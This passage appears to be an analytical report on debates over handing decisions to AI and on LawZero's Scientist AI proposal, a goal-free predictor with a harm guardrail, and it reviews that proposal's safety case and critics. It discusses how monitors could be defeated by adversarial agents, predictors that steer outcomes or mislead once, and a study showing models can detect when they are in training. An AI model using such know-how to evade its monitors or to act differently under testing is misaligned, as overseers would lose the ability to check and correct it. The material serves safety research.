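AI companies sell these combined systems, and in November 2026 their leaders argued in public about how much people should let the systems decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported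 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans like "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original story.

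Amodei's complaint about slogans seems fair, since his rivals sell agents too. His distinction is clear enough for a car and a parliament, but less useful for cases in between. The agriculture ministry handed tasks to its oracle one at a time, and each handover looked sensible, but it never decided to let the oracle govern. The argument from self-driving cars also relies on a measure everyone accepts, the number of accidents. There is no such measure for deciding how to share out an economy, which is one of the jobs Amodei has imagined AI doing.

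Amodei includes writing software from start to finish among the tasks where more automation is often desirable, but he also wants people to supervise AI closely when it helps to build its successors. The distinction may be hardest to apply at his own company, Anthropic, where the two kinds of work are largely the same because Claude writes most of the code and speeds up work on the next model.

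## Scientist AI: an attempt to train a predictor without goals

In April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, asked AI companies not to let an untrusted AI design the next generation. He founded LawZero to develop an alternative. The group wants to use a predictor without goals to check what agents do. Bengio explained the plan to Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

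LawZero proposed *Scientist AI* in 2025. In the summer of 2026, it published a safety case in which it argued that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain conditions held. No other group seems to have worked out in as much detail how training could make an answer-only system safe.

### Claims, facts and explanations

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as an ordinary language model, but a program would first rewrite nearly every sentence as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. LawZero calls this step *contextualization*. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record that the page made this claim would be true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements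 would enter the data as facts.

The predictor then learns to explain the records. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with many possible explanations of the world, favouring simple ones, and reweighting them by how well they fit the data. The best explanation of the web page is that some people falsely believe the Earth is flat, because a flat Earth would conflict with too much other evidence.

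Whenever the system explains why somebody wrote X, it has to consider "X is true" as one possible reason. This gives it practice at judging truth in subjects such as politics, where the data contain few certain facts. People can later ask it whether X is true, rather than what a person would write about X.

A second trained component, the *explainer*, suggests statements that might help answer a question. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the explainer might suggest the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each step, and the system averages the results over several explanations. People can read the suggested statements to see what an answer is based on.

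### The guardrail

Ordinary program code passes questions to the predictor and screens its answers with a check called the *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, the code has the same predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives that answer and if it gives none. If the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a set amount, the system withholds the answer.

The guardrail measures how much an answer increases the log-odds of harm, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. An increase of one percentage point therefore counts for much more when the risk is small. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.04.

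Someone still has to define what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a description good enough to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They hope an imperfect description will be enough, because the predictor should consider several readings of it and report a higher risk if an answer is dangerous under a plausible one. They also assume that giving no answer is safe, which would be wrong if a nurse urgently needed to know whether a dose was lethal.

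When a forecast affects its own outcome, the outside code chooses among the fixed points, using the predictor's estimate of what publishing each one would do. In the newspaper example, it could publish a 10% chance of a bank run rather than 90% because publishing 10% would do less harm. If there is no fixed point, the code can choose the forecast that comes closest to being one. But in the intensive-care unit, that forecast is 70%, which leaves patients without extra care, so the guardrail would have to block it.

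### Training that ignores consequences

*Consequence-invariance* means that nothing in training rewards an answer for its effects. This rules out reinforcement learning on live results. It also rules out releasing several versions of a predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best.

The predictor can still learn that announcing a petrol shortage will empty the petrol stations, but training does not reward it for emptying them. If people later record what happened, those records can become training data for the next predictor.

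Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which requires training to treat possible futures alike if they can be swapped without changing the past or any of the starting probabilities. They illustrate it with a counter that moves one step up or down a number line. As long as the forecast chance of moving up is between 25% and 75%, the real chance will match it. A predictor could therefore steer the counter without ever giving a wrong probability.

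In this example, up and down are interchangeable. If a consequence-invariant predictor forecasts a 75% chance of moving up at +3, it must forecast a 75% chance of moving down at −3. It therefore can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides, since it would have to push up at both +3 and −3. But it could steer the counter to 0, because pushing down at +3 and equally hard up at −3 preserves the symmetry.

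Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. This could be a serious limit. A future in which ministries depend on an AI is not obviously symmetrical to one in which they don't, so the formal condition may do little to prevent steering toward one or the other. The simpler rule against rewarding consequences still applies, and it probably provides more of the protection.

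### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training has no reason to favour a dangerous predictor, it might produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm above a chosen limit. They prove that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define these quantities, they group predictors by *loss*, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of loss, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

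Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the worst level of loss, one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training can multiply this share by at most a thousand. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 100% and therefore useless.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether the two quantities are small. Nobody has measured either, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors with about the same loss as the trained one. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

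The main reason to expect a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all 10,000.

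They call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. A network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so its mistakes on similar questions will probably be correlated. If a predictor has learned that depending on a chatbot is harmless, it could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had learned this, about 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error should conflict with other evidence and so increase the loss. They also require training to include enough safety questions for such errors to noticeably affect the loss.

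The argument for a small C_bad is that training provides no signal about which predictors are dangerous. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares dangerous predictors to winning strategies in Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. But a network trained only to predict strong players' moves plays far better than chance, even though nobody rewards it for winning, because its data are full of people trying to win. Scientist AI's data would be full of people trying to get what they want, so a small C_bad seems to depend on contextualization working well.

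Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the system is safe if the guardrail works with ideal probabilities. But the guardrail could fail even with ideal probabilities, because the risks from harmless-looking answers can add up. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, and these increases accumulated, a risk of one in 100,000 would rise to about 18%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to spread across its answers, but leave the details to future work.

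### Hidden goals and unreported beliefs

Bengio and colleagues leave open the possibility that their training could produce an inner optimizer. They argue that such an optimizer would still need to get many related safety judgements wrong, and that predictors that do so are rare however they arise. Its goal would also have to either be absent from the human-readable explanations or make some of the stated probabilities inconsistent, which training penalizes.

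This reply is weakest against a predictor that misleads people only once. In the earlier treacherous forecast story, the system had to give a 99% chance of an enemy attack instead of 1%. With a guardrail, it would also have to understate the harm of publishing that forecast. The safety case covers harms that need a few very large errors, but the tiny number in the chatbot example came from needing 10,000 errors. Two independent errors at 1% each would give a share of one in 10,000. Statelessness would make a long plan harder to carry out, but misleading people once needs no memory.

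Another objection is that a system may have worked something out without reporting it. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI learns to predict engineers' reports on a power station. It detects from the vibrations that a turbine is about to fail, but also predicts that the engineers will miss this. If someone asks about the turbine, the AI may say that it is fine, as the engineers would.

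Scientist AI's main remedy is to write facts in a separate form. If an operator asks whether the turbine will fail, the explainer might mention the vibrations. The probability of each statement the explainer suggests affects the final answer, so a false explanation should also make the predictions worse. This doesn't help with anything the network represents but can't put into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem is only partly solved.

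Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, the system might still answer "unknown" even when it has the information, but people could trust its confident answers. The guardrail would treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he said the meaning of the statements might drift. "The turbine is safe" could come to mean "engineers would call the turbine safe". He suggested comparing the meanings with those in ordinary language models, but that comparison might miss this drift, because ordinary models also learned from what people say.

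Real systems will never have unlimited data or computing power, so their probabilities will be somewhat inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues answer that the guardrail can leave a margin for error. If it normally accepts risks below 1%, and its estimates may be off by 0.4 percentage points, it should accept only estimates below 0.6%. They add that a shortage of computing power may make the predictor inaccurate, but doesn't give it an incentive to steer people. That seems right, though a margin helps only if the system can estimate its own error. More computing power also can't reveal a danger that the data give no sign of.

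### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case leaves out honest mistakes that happen to do great harm, as well as deliberate misuse. If the predictor wrongly approves a dangerous new agent because it has too little data, the bound doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues also set aside deliberately rigged training data, questions designed to fool the system, and groups of predictors that interact.

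Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks people are probably more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than to lose control of it by accident. One reason is that he sees a technical way to prevent such an accident. He would also have countries sign treaties agreeing to build AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

The safety case also does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, although building them is LawZero's next step. Such an agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and then choose an action. Karnofsky described a similar planning loop in 2011, but his had no safety check and reported the chosen action instead of taking it. Bengio says that similar mathematics can keep such an agent safe if developers train the part that chooses actions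 together with the guardrail. The agent could then learn to avoid situations where the guardrail is unreliable instead of exploiting them.

He is much less confident about a guardrail facing an agent that somebody else has trained to defeat it. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because every neural network makes mistakes that a clever enough opponent could find. This matters for LawZero's short-term plan to put the guardrail around other companies' agents. Those agents may not be trying to defeat it, and an independent check should catch many bad actions. But the protection would be weakest against a very capable agent with goals of its own, the kind that worries Bengio most.

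### Could anyone build it in time?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the proposal can't work as written. One objection, familiar from the debate about tool AI, is that a plan for curing cancer could include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such a plan, but it can do so only if it detects the danger.

The post also argues that a system can't learn causes from observation alone. People who carry lighters get more lung cancer, for example, but taking away their lighters wouldn't protect them. A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects, and that people's writing about causes is usually right. The author answered that a system relying on this would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

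Bengio answers that the predictor can learn from records of what other people and agents did and what followed. It can also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, but a person or an agent would still have to run it. The predictor could therefore learn a lot about causes without acting, but automated research would need the kind of agent that the safety case leaves out.

Another objection is that nobody knows how to build a formal language that matches the real world. This is less of a problem for the 2026 version, which uses ordinary sentences and doesn't need a mathematical definition of harm. But contextualization then has to sort those sentences correctly, and Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve without giving an algorithm. They also call the formal version of consequence-invariance a strong requirement that would be hard to certify by testing a finished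 system.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be about as expensive to train as an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and most of the same methods. Wiblin suggested that a company using it to monitor an equally capable agent would need roughly twice the computing power, and Bengio agreed, though he thinks a specialized guardrail could be smaller. The mathematical argument applies only to a predictor trained from scratch. Training one at full scale would cost billions of dollars. As of April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was hoping for hundreds of millions from governments.

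Bengio accepts that the full system may come too late, so he wants each stage to be useful by itself. The first would be a rough guardrail, possibly an existing model with some further training. It wouldn't have the mathematical guarantee, but he thinks it would probably still be safer than current monitors. He also argues that it would be irrational not to try when the stakes are so high. The stakes are a good reason to fund the research, but they don't make the full system likely to arrive in time.

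Even a finished predictor might struggle to compete. LawZero announced that its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but customers also pay for AI systems that act. A reader commenting on Wiblin's summary of the interview imagined two armies, one whose AI advises soldiers where to aim and another whose AI fires the gun. The reader thought the second would have a large advantage and expected something similar in business. Bengio's planned agent is partly an answer to this. He also thinks better reasoning could make his design more capable than current models. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably have invested more in the design if that were true. Bengio replied that they didn't yet understand it and were too busy competing to give it much attention.

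Other readers disagreed about how people would use an honest and slightly superhuman predictor. One was hopeful because developers could ask whether their safety plan would fail, and might be told that the chance of disaster was 88.5%. Another expected most people to skip that question and ask how to build superintelligence. This reader also expected some developers who were warned of disaster to go ahead anyway, for fear that someone more reckless would build it first. Both thought the outcome would depend on restraining the more dangerous approaches, which an honest predictor could not enforce even if it recommended doing so.

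### Experiments so far

LawZero doesn't seem to have published any test of a Scientist AI predictor. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed one experimental study, of ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance was *dropout*, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, so a model that notices it might be able to tell when it is in training. This supports Bengio's worry that models may behave differently when developers are testing them, but it doesn't show that his alternative works.

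Work on the predictor continues. LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources in July for training and testing the predictor's main components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something LawZero was building.

Bengio wants to run two experiments. The first would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The second would give larger existing models increasing amounts of Scientist AI training and check whether they become less deceptive without becoming less capable. His group has found that almost any further training lowers the scores of most downloadable models on standard tests, probably because their makers had tuned them to those tests. The researchers will therefore need better tests to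 tell whether Scientist AI training makes a model less capable or only undoes this tuning.
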